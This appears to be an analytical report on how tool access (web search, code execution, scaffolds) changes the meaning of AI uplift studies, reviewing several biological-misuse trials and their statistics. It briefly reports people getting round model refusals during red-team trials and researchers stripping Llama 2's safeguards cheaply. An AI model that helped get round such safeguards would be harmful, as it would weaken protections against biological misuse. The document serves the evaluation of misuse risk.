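# How web search, code execution and agent scaffolding change what AI uplift claims mean

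## What uplift measures and how tools enter the measurement

Uplift is how much access to an AI system improves a person's performance on a task, compared with the other resources that person has. The term is used mostly for hazardous tasks. AI developers and governments want to know whether a chatbot or a coding agent makes someone more likely to succeed at a biological or cyber attack than a search engine and a library already do, and they use the answer to decide how to release a model and which safeguards to add. To find out, researchers run human uplift studies, in which they give one group of participants the AI system, have another group work without it, and compare the results on a harmless stand-in for the task of concern. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists experienced in such studies. The specialists discussed 16 studies,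 of which six dealt with biology and three were not expected ever to become public.

A finding such as "the model gives little uplift" applies to a particular person, task, comparison arm (the group that works without the AI system, usually with the internet alone) and system. The system includes the model and any tools that let it search the web, run code or act in a loop. OpenAI's early-2024 biology trial, for example, tested GPT-4 without browsing or code execution. Developers usually name the model but often leave out which of these tools it had. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), observes that developers' model reports frequently lack basic details of method.

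### From a model to an agent

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) defines a model as trained parameters plus an architecture, and a system as the model plus further components, including an interface. Nobody uses a model on its own, so every uplift study tests a system, and these systems differ a good deal.

Suppose a person wants to know whether summers in her town have become drier. In a chat-only condition, the model can only exchange messages with her. It can explain which months to compare and describe what it learned in training about the region's climate, but it has no figures for last summer, and the rainfall figure it gives for any particular July may be wrong.

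Retrieval means fetching text from the web or a document store and placing it in the model's context, the text it works from when answering. This supplies missing facts and updates old ones. For example, retrieval can give the model a weather service's table that includes last summer. For many questions, though, the model already has the facts it needs. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), a study of tools that a model does not need, pairs a request to convert 100 dollars into euros, which calls for a tool, with a question about the euro's currency code, which does not.

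Code execution lets the model run programs and read their output, which improves its arithmetic and data handling. A model that works out a sixty-year rainfall average in text will probably make a mistake that a ten-line program would avoid. An implausible result may also reveal that half the file is in inches.

A scaffold, which some benchmark bodies call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. An agent is a model in a scaffold that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The rainfall agent finds the table, notices that the station closed in 1994, looks for a neighbouring one, reruns its program and draws the chart. A chat-only user has to copy each result by hand and decide whether to continue after each step, and many people would stop at the closed station. Scaffolds help mainly by keeping the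 work going over many steps when a user might give up.

Evaluators treat all of this as elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, scaffolds or training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold.

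### Uplift as a difference between two probabilities

For a task that a person either completes or does not, the definition is short:

Uplift = P(success | person with system S and baseline B) − P(success | person with B)

B is whatever the person has anyway, such as a search engine, textbooks and her own training. S is the whole system, including the model and its tools, scaffold, instructions and safety filters. If a developer switches on code execution, S changes and the first probability may change, but the second stays the same. One model therefore has a separate uplift value for each system built on it, even for the same person and task.

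*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tools in agents, frames the problem in terms of the estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. The clinical-trial guideline that Zhang borrows from requires five attributes for an estimand: the population, the treatment, the outcome variable, the handling of events during the study (such as an agent never calling a tool) and the summary measure. Adding a tool changes the treatment, so a trial with tools estimates a different quantity from a chat-only trial, rather than estimating the same quantity more precisely.

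S can also change without the researchers' knowledge. One specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was designing a cyber security study around public models that could run code and install Python packages. The provider then updated the model under the same name, and it began to refuse more requests. B also varies, since some studies limit the comparison arm to basic web search and others allow human experts or other software. Search engines now include AI summaries too. If B already contains a good model, uplift shrinks even though S is as capable as before.

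*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of "uplift" among leading organisations. OpenAI, for example, has at times used it to mean a change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that one developer sets a threshold of "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools without specifying how much is material. *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for a well-scoped claim: the population and task, the AI access condition, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the human outcome, the comparison and the study period. In this template, the tools available with the AI are part of the access condition.

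### An invented example with five steps

In this made-up example, a task has five steps, all of which must succeed, and a person with a chat-only model gets each one right with probability 0.8, independently of the rest. Her chance of finishing is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. If the same model can also run code, and this raises the probability to 0.95 for the two steps that involve calculations, her chance of finishing rises to 0.8³ × 0.95², or 0.46. Suppose also that people with the internet alone finish 30% of the time. A chat-only trial would then show an uplift of 3 percentage points, which researchers could fairly call small, while a trial with code execution would show 16.

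| Comparison (invented data) | Success rates | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone → chat-only | 0.30 → 0.33 | 0.03 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Chat-only → code execution | 0.33 → 0.46 | 0.13 | 1.41 | 1.76 |
| Internet alone → code execution | 0.30 → 0.46 | 0.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 |

The difference gives the extra successes per hundred people. The risk ratio divides one success rate by the other. The odds ratio divides the odds, p/(1 − p), in the same way, and it exceeds the risk ratio when success is common. An odds ratio of 2.00 here describes a rise from 30% to 46%, which is well short of a doubling. When success is rare, the two ratios are nearly equal. If the three steps that code does not affect had a probability of 0.3 each, the totals would be 0.017 and 0.024. The risk ratio would still be 1.41 and the odds ratio would be 1.42, but the difference would be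 less than one percentage point.

Published work measures uplift as either a difference or a ratio. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines it as a difference in risk, while *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the probability of a successful attack with AI by the baseline probability. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, also prefer a ratio. The ratio becomes infinite when people alone never succeed, which they treat as a sign of a new capability. In a small trial, it may only mean that nobody in the comparison group happened to succeed. They suggest a ratio of five as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting. For success rates, a ratio that high is impossible once the baseline passes 20%, since no rate exceeds 100%. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless both rates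 are reported with it.

Multiplying step probabilities is a simplification, though risk modellers use much the same structure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives each tactic that an attack requires its own probability of success. Simple multiplication leaves out retries, which agents can make. If each attempt at a step succeeds 80% of the time, an agent that notices a failure and retries once completes the step 96% of the time, and completes five such steps 82% of the time. These figures are optimistic, because a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first. If one step takes manual skill and the person succeeds at it only 10% of the time, no improvement to the other four can raise the overall success rate above 10%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points along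 a protocol instead of asking once whether uplift occurred. Such measurements would show which steps a tool had changed.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model completes a task in a chat-only test, it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a result a lower bound. The result may not amount to uplift, because people with internet access may manage the task without the model. A failure sets no upper bound, since the same model may succeed with further training, a new scaffold or another way of interacting with it. A chat-only failure therefore does not show that a tool-enabled system, one that can call at least one outside tool, would fail.

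*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) ran six open models without tools on 2,700 test tasks of graded difficulty. The models solved 69.4% of the easy tasks and 15.5% of the hard ones, which the researchers had built to require a tool. The 15.5% mostly reflects the missing tool, and it would be a poor guide to how the same models would perform with one.

Tools can make results worse, so a chat-only success does not guarantee that every product built on the model will do as well. In a preliminary experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), four models estimated quantities with and without web search. Search made the estimates worse overall, and Claude Sonnet's median error rose by 140%. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that most models did worse with tools than by reasoning alone on tables and mathematics, where they still had to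 combine the values the tools returned. A determined user who can switch search off would do so and keep the chat-only ability.

A chat-only failure still has some value as evidence. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) tested agents that work with both images and text and found few problems that they solved only with tools. How much tools would help depends on why the attempt failed. Retrieval may well let a person who lacked a recent fact succeed, but it will do much less for one who could not carry out a physical step.

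*Principles and Guidelines* stresses that a null result in a trial does not show that an effect is absent, however large the p-value. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to run equivalence tests instead, which check whether the effect lies within bounds fixed in advance. Even if a chat-only trial passes such a test, the bounds apply only to uplift from chat without tools.

### A trial that would isolate the effect of tools

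The comparison takes little effort when no people take part. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of how models learn to use tools, ran each model on the same 6,431 questions with tools on and off, kept the settings and scoring fixed, and calculated the difference in scores. A person can't attempt the same task fresh twice, so a human trial needs separate groups. Researchers would randomly assign participants to use the internet alone, the internet plus a chat-only model, or the internet plus the same model with tools. The chat-only group's score minus the internet group's score is the uplift of the chat system. The tool group's score minus the chat-only group's score is what the tools add. These two differences sum to the uplift of the tool-enabled system.

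Everything else has to match: the model snapshot, interface, training, time allowed and grading, preferably with graders who do not know which system each participant had. The internet arm has to stay free of AI, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) blocked even the AI overviews in search results. Separating the effect of search from that of code would require more arms and an offline code environment. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) gave models both tools without blocking the code interpreter's network access, and notes that it had no isolated code-only condition.

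The analysis should compare people by the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they used the tools. Looking only at runs in which the model called a tool can badly mislead. In Zhang's counterexample, the tool is useless and runs succeed half the time regardless, but the agent happens to call the tool only in runs that succeed. Compared with independent runs without the tool, those runs show a gain of 50 percentage points. Zhang also separates a tool's total effect, including that of the extra computation it uses, from its effect under a common budget. For misuse, the total effect is probably the one to report, since an attacker gets both the tool and the extra computation.

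Two studies of harmless tasks come close to this design. *Dr. Claw* (2026) compared researchers who used no AI, ordinary AI assistants or an agent workspace. Output scores rose in that order, but the figures for the first two conditions came from participants' recollections. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) randomly assigned participants to a plain chatbot or one of two versions of an agent. It had no internet-only arm, so it measured what the agents added to a chatbot, but not the uplift of either over internet access alone.

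Cost is the likely obstacle. To detect the hypothetical rise from 0.33 to 0.46 with 80% power at the usual 5% level, a trial needs about 200 people per arm, or 600 across three arms. The median study in Paskov and colleagues' sample had 110 participants, and a three-arm trial of that size would miss the effect of code execution more than three times out of four.

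## Three biological uplift trials from 2024: GPT-4, RAND and Llama 3

In 2024, OpenAI, the US research organisation RAND and Meta each published a trial in which people researched or planned a fictional biological attack (or, in some of Meta's scenarios, a chemical one). Some participants had only the internet, and others also had a language model. None of the trials found a statistically significant uplift. The models are far behind current ones, and later trials with novices have used newer systems, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But people still cite them, usually without mentioning that the three organisations gave their models quite different access to tools.

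The internet-only group was a recent improvement. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the evidence, notes that a 2023 exercise with students had no such group. Without one, the exercise could not show whether chatbots gave the students anything that a search engine would not.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) tested 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group was randomly assigned to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus GPT-4. Participants in the internet-only group could be disqualified for using generative AI, including the AI features of search engines. Everyone worked alone and had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each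 stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan.

Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included all the key steps) and completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out). A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it. Walsh (2024), in a critique for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that such a person could score about the same as someone who had found nothing correct. The rule would also hide any help that GPT-4 gave that person with the later steps.

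With GPT-4, mean accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. GPT-4 did not save time. None of the differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when researchers run many tests. OpenAI's main conclusion was that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

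OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested only that and made no correction. With about 25 people in each group, the trial could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also notes that in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, while the usual statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms.

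GPT-4 had no tools in this trial. OpenAI lists this as a limitation, explaining that its security measures ruled out browsing and Advanced Data Analysis, ChatGPT's feature for running code. The servers sat behind a firewall in a restricted domain, and a browsing model would presumably have had to send queries about dangerous topics to outside websites. OpenAI adds that such tools could "non-trivially improve the usefulness of our models".

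The restriction fits poorly with one of the trial's design principles, to draw out everything the model could do. To that end, OpenAI trained the participants in prompting and gave the experts a research-only GPT-4 that would answer hazardous questions. The students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. About 10% of their conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', so expertise alone may not explain why the experts gained more. The experts' system refused less often than the public ChatGPT, but it could not search the web or run code, which paying ChatGPT users could already do.

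### How the caveat about tools got lost

OpenAI's own summary omits the caveat about tools. The headline and overview describe the AI condition only as access to GPT-4. The overview mentions tools once, in a hypothetical about a model that operates remote laboratories. It does include a different caveat, that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

Next to the accuracy figures, OpenAI warns that the experts' gain might not appear with public versions of GPT-4, because they have more safeguards. Readers who see the result therefore also see why the real figure could be lower, but the reason it could be higher, the missing tools, appears only in the list of limitations. When OpenAI discusses why its conclusion differs from RAND's, it considers refusals, sample size, scoring, team size and duration, but not tools.

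The omission matters most for the phrase "at most". It sets an upper limit on how much GPT-4 helps, but OpenAI itself says the model might have helped more with browsing and code execution.

Walsh examined the OpenAI and RAND trials in March 2024. He questioned the statistical correction, the small samples and the narrow scenarios, but did not discuss tools. He also asked future evaluators to name the models they test, which RAND had not done.

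In a December paper, Peppin and colleagues list OpenAI's trial in a table as a study of GPT-4 with 100 participants and no statistically significant uplift. The table has columns for sample size, internet comparison, expertise, findings, model and third-party involvement, but none for tools. In the text, they repeat OpenAI's caveat about physical construction but leave out the one about tools. They conclude that "current, publicly available LLMs" do not meaningfully increase the risk compared with internet access. But the most widely used public product could search the web and run code, and OpenAI had tested it with both switched off. The table also omits Meta's trial, published four months earlier, in which the model had tools.

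Two citing works are a small sample, and both are otherwise careful about method. Peppin and colleagues even criticise the studies for a lack of transparency. They almost certainly saw the limitation, which has its own numbered entry, so they probably did not think it affected the conclusion.

### RAND's trial of two unnamed models

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) studied teams instead of individuals. Its main comparison used 12 "red cells" of three researchers each, who played malicious groups in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet plus a model the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet plus LLM B. The cells had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write an operational plan.

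Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. The viability score is the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), because an attack would need both parts to work. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3.0, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2.

Plans averaged 3.52 with the internet alone, 3.64 with LLM A and 2.96 with LLM B. Across both models, the cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower than those without one (p = 0.64). No plan was rated satisfactory. The published t-value implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a 95% confidence interval would be wide, running from a loss of roughly 1.2 points to a gain of roughly 0.8. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they would have needed ten times the sample to detect a difference of 0.22. In its abstract, RAND makes the broader claim that the existing generation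 of models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

It is unclear whether LLM A and LLM B had tools. Mouton and colleagues write that the cells used them only through a custom chat interface, but don't say whether the models could search or run code. The "restrictions on tool usage" they mention applied to the participants, who had to avoid the dark web, printed material and sources in other languages.

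The cells' comments suggest that the models were probably chat-only, but the published account does not confirm it. One cell with LLM A said that the model saved time but seemed to have nothing beyond the literature, and another gave up on it and went back to Google. Cells with LLM B said that they had to check its answers online. The comments are not conclusive, because people also check the answers of models that can search.

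Refusals also complicate the result. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. A search tool would have made little difference if the model still refused those questions.

The trial also provides no evidence about models released after the summer of 2023. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

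### Meta's trial of Llama 3 with search and code

Meta gave its model tools. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper that accompanied the model's release in July, describes six-hour scenarios in which teams of two wrote fictional plans for a biological or chemical attack. Each team's members had either no formal training or some training and practical experience. Control teams used the internet alone. The other teams also had Llama 3 with web search that could read PDFs, document retrieval, and code execution through Python and Wolfram Alpha, a computational service. The researchers had loaded hundreds of relevant scientific papers into the system for retrieval.

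The assisted teams therefore had a library that the researchers had compiled by keyword search, as well as a model with tools. The paper mentions no equivalent for the control teams. If the trial had found an uplift, the library might have accounted for some of it.

Subject experts scored each plan at four stages, followed a structured process to reduce bias, and pooled the scores. Meta reported "no significant uplift in performance related to usage of the Llama 3 model". The same was true when it analysed the two model sizes separately and the chemical and biological scenarios separately. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

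*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is much more specific about the tools than about the result. It omits the number of teams, their scores, the effect size and the confidence interval. Meta reports that a power analysis confirmed the sample was large enough, but does not state what size of effect the trial could detect. The paper also does not report how often the model searched or ran code. If it rarely did either, the trial shows that making these tools available did not help the teams much, but it shows little about what the tools can do when used well.

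The tools may also have had little chance to help if Llama 3 refused the teams' questions. In *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1*, the Center for AI Policy objects that Meta seems to have tested only the version with its safety training intact. Anyone can download Llama's weights and modify them, and the Center notes that researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 2 for $200. Meta does not report refusals in the uplift study, so it is hard to tell how much they mattered, but RAND's experience with LLM A suggests they could have mattered a good deal.

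| | OpenAI | Mouton and colleagues | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 individuals | 12 main teams of three | Teams of two, number not given |
| Time allowed | 5 hours | 80 hours per person | 6 hours |
| Model | GPT-4 | Two unnamed models | Llama 3, two sizes |
| Web search by the model | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Document retrieval | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Code execution | No | Not stated | Yes |
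| Refusals | Rare for experts, more common for students | Frequent with LLM A | Not reported |
| Result | Accuracy +0.88 (experts) and +0.25 (students), not significant | Viability −0.22, not significant | "No significant uplift", no figures |

### Could the participants do the searching themselves?

One reply to OpenAI's caveat is that switching off browsing mostly changed who did the searching. Everyone in the trial had internet access, so they could have found any page that a model searching the open web would find. Participants could also paste a page into the chat, which would give the model much the same text as a search tool.

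RAND's trial lends this some support. When the red cells struggled to get useful answers, Mouton and colleagues added a "black cell" of people skilled at getting round a model's refusals. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. From the chat logs and conversations with the team, the researchers concluded that the biological part of the plan owed its score mainly to diligent reading of the academic literature, not to the model, so people who read the literature well may not need a model to search it for them. However, only four experts scored this plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar drop would have put it below the best red cell, which scored 5.11.

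Two other teams had access to the same literature and did much worse. They had operational experience but little background in biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25 despite having both the internet and a model. They could have pasted any paper into the chat, but they first had to find the right one and see that it mattered. The people who would gain most from a model that can search are probably those least able to find the papers themselves.

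It also matters whether the participant or the model reads a source. If a participant reads an article and then asks the model a question from memory, the model answers from its training and cannot detect that the article contradicts its answer. A model with retrieval can compare dozens of documents in minutes, follow references from one to the next and change its query based on what it finds.

In OpenAI's trial, both experts and students also opened fewer web pages per question when they had GPT-4, and a small share relied on it entirely. They had time to search more, since the median participant finished in a little over three of the five hours. They seem to have used GPT-4 in place of a search engine, even though it could not search. OpenAI notes that the experts' version sometimes cited nonexistent sources and gave web addresses for them. With browsing, the model could have tried to open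 those addresses.

Checking a model's answers by hand also takes effort. One RAND cell thought LLM B might be "net neutral" once they had verified its answers. Another was pleased with LLM B's answers but received the lowest score of the 12 red cells. Mouton and colleagues suggest unchecked errors as one possible reason for the low scores of the cells using LLM B. Web search might not have prevented such errors, since it can also make a model's answers worse, as it did in the estimation experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*.

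Participants' own web searches do not replace a code execution tool. Without the tool, a participant would have to copy the model's code into a programming environment, run it, paste the error message back into the chat and repeat this until the program worked. Some websites run code for free, but people who cannot program may not know about them or know what to do when the code fails. OpenAI's description of the permitted resources mentions databases, articles and search engines, but not a programming environment.

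The lack of code execution probably made little difference to these results, though. OpenAI scored participants on the steps and details they wrote down, and running a program would have improved few of those answers. It matters more when someone applies the results to work that involves calculation or data analysis, which OpenAI did not set out to test.

The objection is therefore strongest for skilled people with time to spare who need only a few facts. It is weaker for novices and for questions that require comparing many documents, and it does not apply to code. None of the trials measured the size of the remaining gap.

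### Why the three results cannot be pooled

A reader might want to compare Llama 3, which had tools, with GPT-4, which did not, and treat the difference as the effect of tools. But each trial compared its own AI system with the internet alone. Subtracting one trial's uplift from the other's gives:

Uplift in Meta's trial − uplift in OpenAI's trial = effect of tools + effect of every other difference between the trials

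The trials had other large differences. They used different models with different safeguards, and one tested individuals while the other tested pairs. OpenAI's participants answered five unconnected questions, while Meta's wrote a whole plan. If tools had raised scores by a point and a less cooperative model had lowered them by a point, the two trials would have shown the same uplift.

Larger samples or pooling would reduce random error, but they could not separate the effect of tools from other differences between the trials, because the tool condition changes only when the trial changes. None of the trials had two AI groups that used the same model with different tools. RAND had two AI groups, but they used different models. OpenAI used two versions of GPT-4, which differed in their refusals, and gave one to the experts and the other to the students.

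The three null results do not rule out an effect of tools, either, but Meta's is evidence against the strong claim that these models showed no significant uplift only because they lacked tools. Llama 3 could search, read papers and run code, and its users still did not do significantly better than the control teams.

How much that should count depends on the size of the effect Meta observed. The three trials used different scales. OpenAI scored single answers from 1 to 10, RAND scored whole plans from 1 to 9, and Meta combined several measures into a composite. Analysts often compare such results by converting each effect to standard deviations, which requires the effect and the spread of the scores. RAND published average scores and t-values, and OpenAI published its data. Meta published neither an effect nor a spread, so the one trial in which the model certainly had tools cannot be included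 in this comparison.

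## The 2025 laboratory trial with novices

The 2024 trials scored what people wrote. In the summer of 2025, the US research nonprofit Active Site tested whether language models help beginners do the laboratory work itself. It published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial found no significant uplift, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because few people in either group succeeded and the paper does not state which tools the models had.

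### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Everyone worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions.

The five tasks resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the materials were harmless. Three tasks formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. The other two were pipetting and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.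 Couriers shuffled the samples from both groups together before giving them to the assessors, so the assessors did not know who had used a model.

The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters developers use to block hazardous requests. This removed one source of the refusals that had complicated RAND's trial, though a model can also refuse because of its training.

| Task | Internet alone | Internet plus models | Difference in points (95% interval) |
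|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which five people in the internet group and four in the model group achieved (P = 0.759). The test was one-sided, meaning it could only detect better performance by the model group, so the p-value is high partly because that group did slightly worse.

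### Few successes and low statistical power

Active Site had planned for much higher success rates. Based on pilot simulations, it expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core sequence, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. Because only 6.6% of the internet group finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, here a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. It had about a 75% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%.

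Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, points out that one or two lucky participants can change such a result. If three more people in the model group had succeeded, the success rates would have been 9.1% in that group and 6.6% in the comparison group, and the main finding would have been described as a promising trend.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, an analysis they chose after seeing how few people had succeeded. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On the statistical model's assumptions, there is an 85.5% probability that the AI models help at all. The estimate is for a single typical task, so it does not contradict the lower success rate for the whole sequence.

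The abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That fairly describes the best estimate, but the interval runs from a loss of about a quarter to a gain of more than two and a half times, which most people would call substantial. The results make a very large effect unlikely but are consistent with either a moderate effect or none.

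### Progress through intermediate steps

Completion is a coarse measure when so few people finish, so the researchers also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, ranging from starting a task to meeting its success criterion. The model group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them, all but the final step of the cloning task. Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, with no explanation for the different count.

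These 21 results depend on one another, because anyone who reached the fourth step of a task had also passed the earlier ones. A group in which more people start a task will therefore tend to lead at the later steps too. The researchers allowed for this by analysing only the furthest step each person reached. From that analysis, they estimated the probability that the models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

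The clearest gain was in cell culture, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with the models and 63% without them (P = 0.025). The researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes, so this result calls for some caution. Still, a person who gets further in eight weeks might well finish in twelve, and a yes-or-no measure at the end of week eight would not show that progress.

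### Which tools the models had

The paper does not say whether the models could search the web, run code or use deep research, a feature that runs long automated searches and then writes a report. Its methods section and table of permitted AI products list model families. Its usage data cover prompts, uploaded images and tokens (the word fragments that models process), but not searches or code run by a model. The only product features it discusses are image uploads and those covered in the four-hour training course that all participants took before random assignment, such as image input and document reading.

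Some of the models probably had tools. By mid-2025, the ordinary ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps all offered web search, and ChatGPT could run Python. Participants opened the models in a browser on laptops that the study provided, and if they were using the ordinary apps, they would have had these tools. But the models ran without their usual classifiers, so the accounts were not ordinary, and whoever set them up may have changed other settings too.

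The system also varied between participants and over time. Participants could switch between models or use several at once. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the final week. Even a full list of tools would therefore describe a mixture of systems.

So the trial can't be classified as chat-only or tool-enabled, and which it was affects how to interpret the results. The paper reports that models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the cloning task. If code execution was off, its absence may explain some of those errors. If it was on, novices still got bad answers, and a developer could cite the trial as weak evidence that code execution adds little for such users. Active Site recorded the chat logs, so anyone with access to them could probably settle the question by counting how often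 the models searched or ran a program.

About 40% of the model group never used the option to upload images, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped the model diagnose the problem. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the interval for that comparison is wide, and people may have used the models more when they were struggling.

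The researchers warn that the result may not show how much people would gain from more capable systems with "additional scaffolding and tools", such as easier interfaces or links to laboratory automation. They also caution against treating it as a worst case. In a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, explains that such a trial measures both a model's ability and the participants' skill in using it. Outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a model more useful, so an eight-week trial of the latest models may end before those tools exist.

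Active Site also made the work easier than it would be in reality by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplifying the cloning task and letting participants do the tasks separately. Novices starting from nothing would presumably succeed less often in both groups, but the uplift could be larger or smaller.

### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and from RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The paper concentrates on a part of the cloning task that participants could do entirely on a computer, with no manual skill. Before starting at the bench, they had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method of joining them.

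In the original data, 60 of the 77 people in the model group requested materials, and 56 of those were coded as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task. It looked as though nearly everyone had solved the computational part and most then failed at the lab work.

The original coding was too generous. Many of the 56 had requested both correct and incorrect pieces of DNA, and the notebooks showed that many then used the incorrect ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded each person by what they used in their last attempt. By that measure, 27 people had used an unworkable combination, including the four already coded as wrong. Four more had the right pieces but used the wrong method.

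| Outcome for the 77 people with models | Original coding | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong pieces or wrong method | 4 | 31 |
| Workable choice, but no success | 44 | 17 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

The success rate at the hands-on step therefore rises from 12 out of 56 (21%) to 12 out of 29 (41%). Rodriguez and colleagues say that the rate "could be as high as 41%", because nobody knows how the people with an unworkable design would have done with a workable one, and some would surely have failed at the bench anyway.

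The 27 people who moved out of the "correct" category would probably have done worse at the bench than the other 29, because people who choose correctly are probably more careful or better prepared on average. Coding by the last attempt may also inflate the rate. If someone chose correctly, failed at the bench, blamed the design and switched to a wrong one, the recoding would count them as a design failure and drop a real bench failure from the calculation. If none of the 27 could have succeeded at the bench, the rate would fall back to 21%. The sample is also small, and even taken at face value, 12 out of 29 has a 95% interval from about 26% to 59%.

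A novice may have chosen wrongly because they left out information the model needed or ignored good advice, so a wrong choice does not always mean the model answered wrongly. Rodriguez and colleagues did find that the transcripts contained frequent incorrect advice and that the 2025 models handled poorly written questions badly. They attribute the low uplift partly to model mistakes, which seems about right. But the counts above cover only the group with models. Estimating how much the models' mistakes reduced uplift would also require knowing how often the internet group chose correctly under the same recoding.

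### Newer models or better tools?

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. In their summary of this finding, they do not name the newer models or say whether those models could run code.

Without those details, nobody can credit the improvement to tools. Working out how pieces of DNA fit together involves comparing long strings of letters, which a program does exactly and a model working in text may get wrong. A 2026 model might succeed because its training made it better at the comparison, or because it wrote a program. To separate the two, researchers could put the participants' original questions to a 2025 model and a 2026 model, each with and without code execution:

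Total improvement = (new model without code − old model without code) + (new model with code − new model without code)

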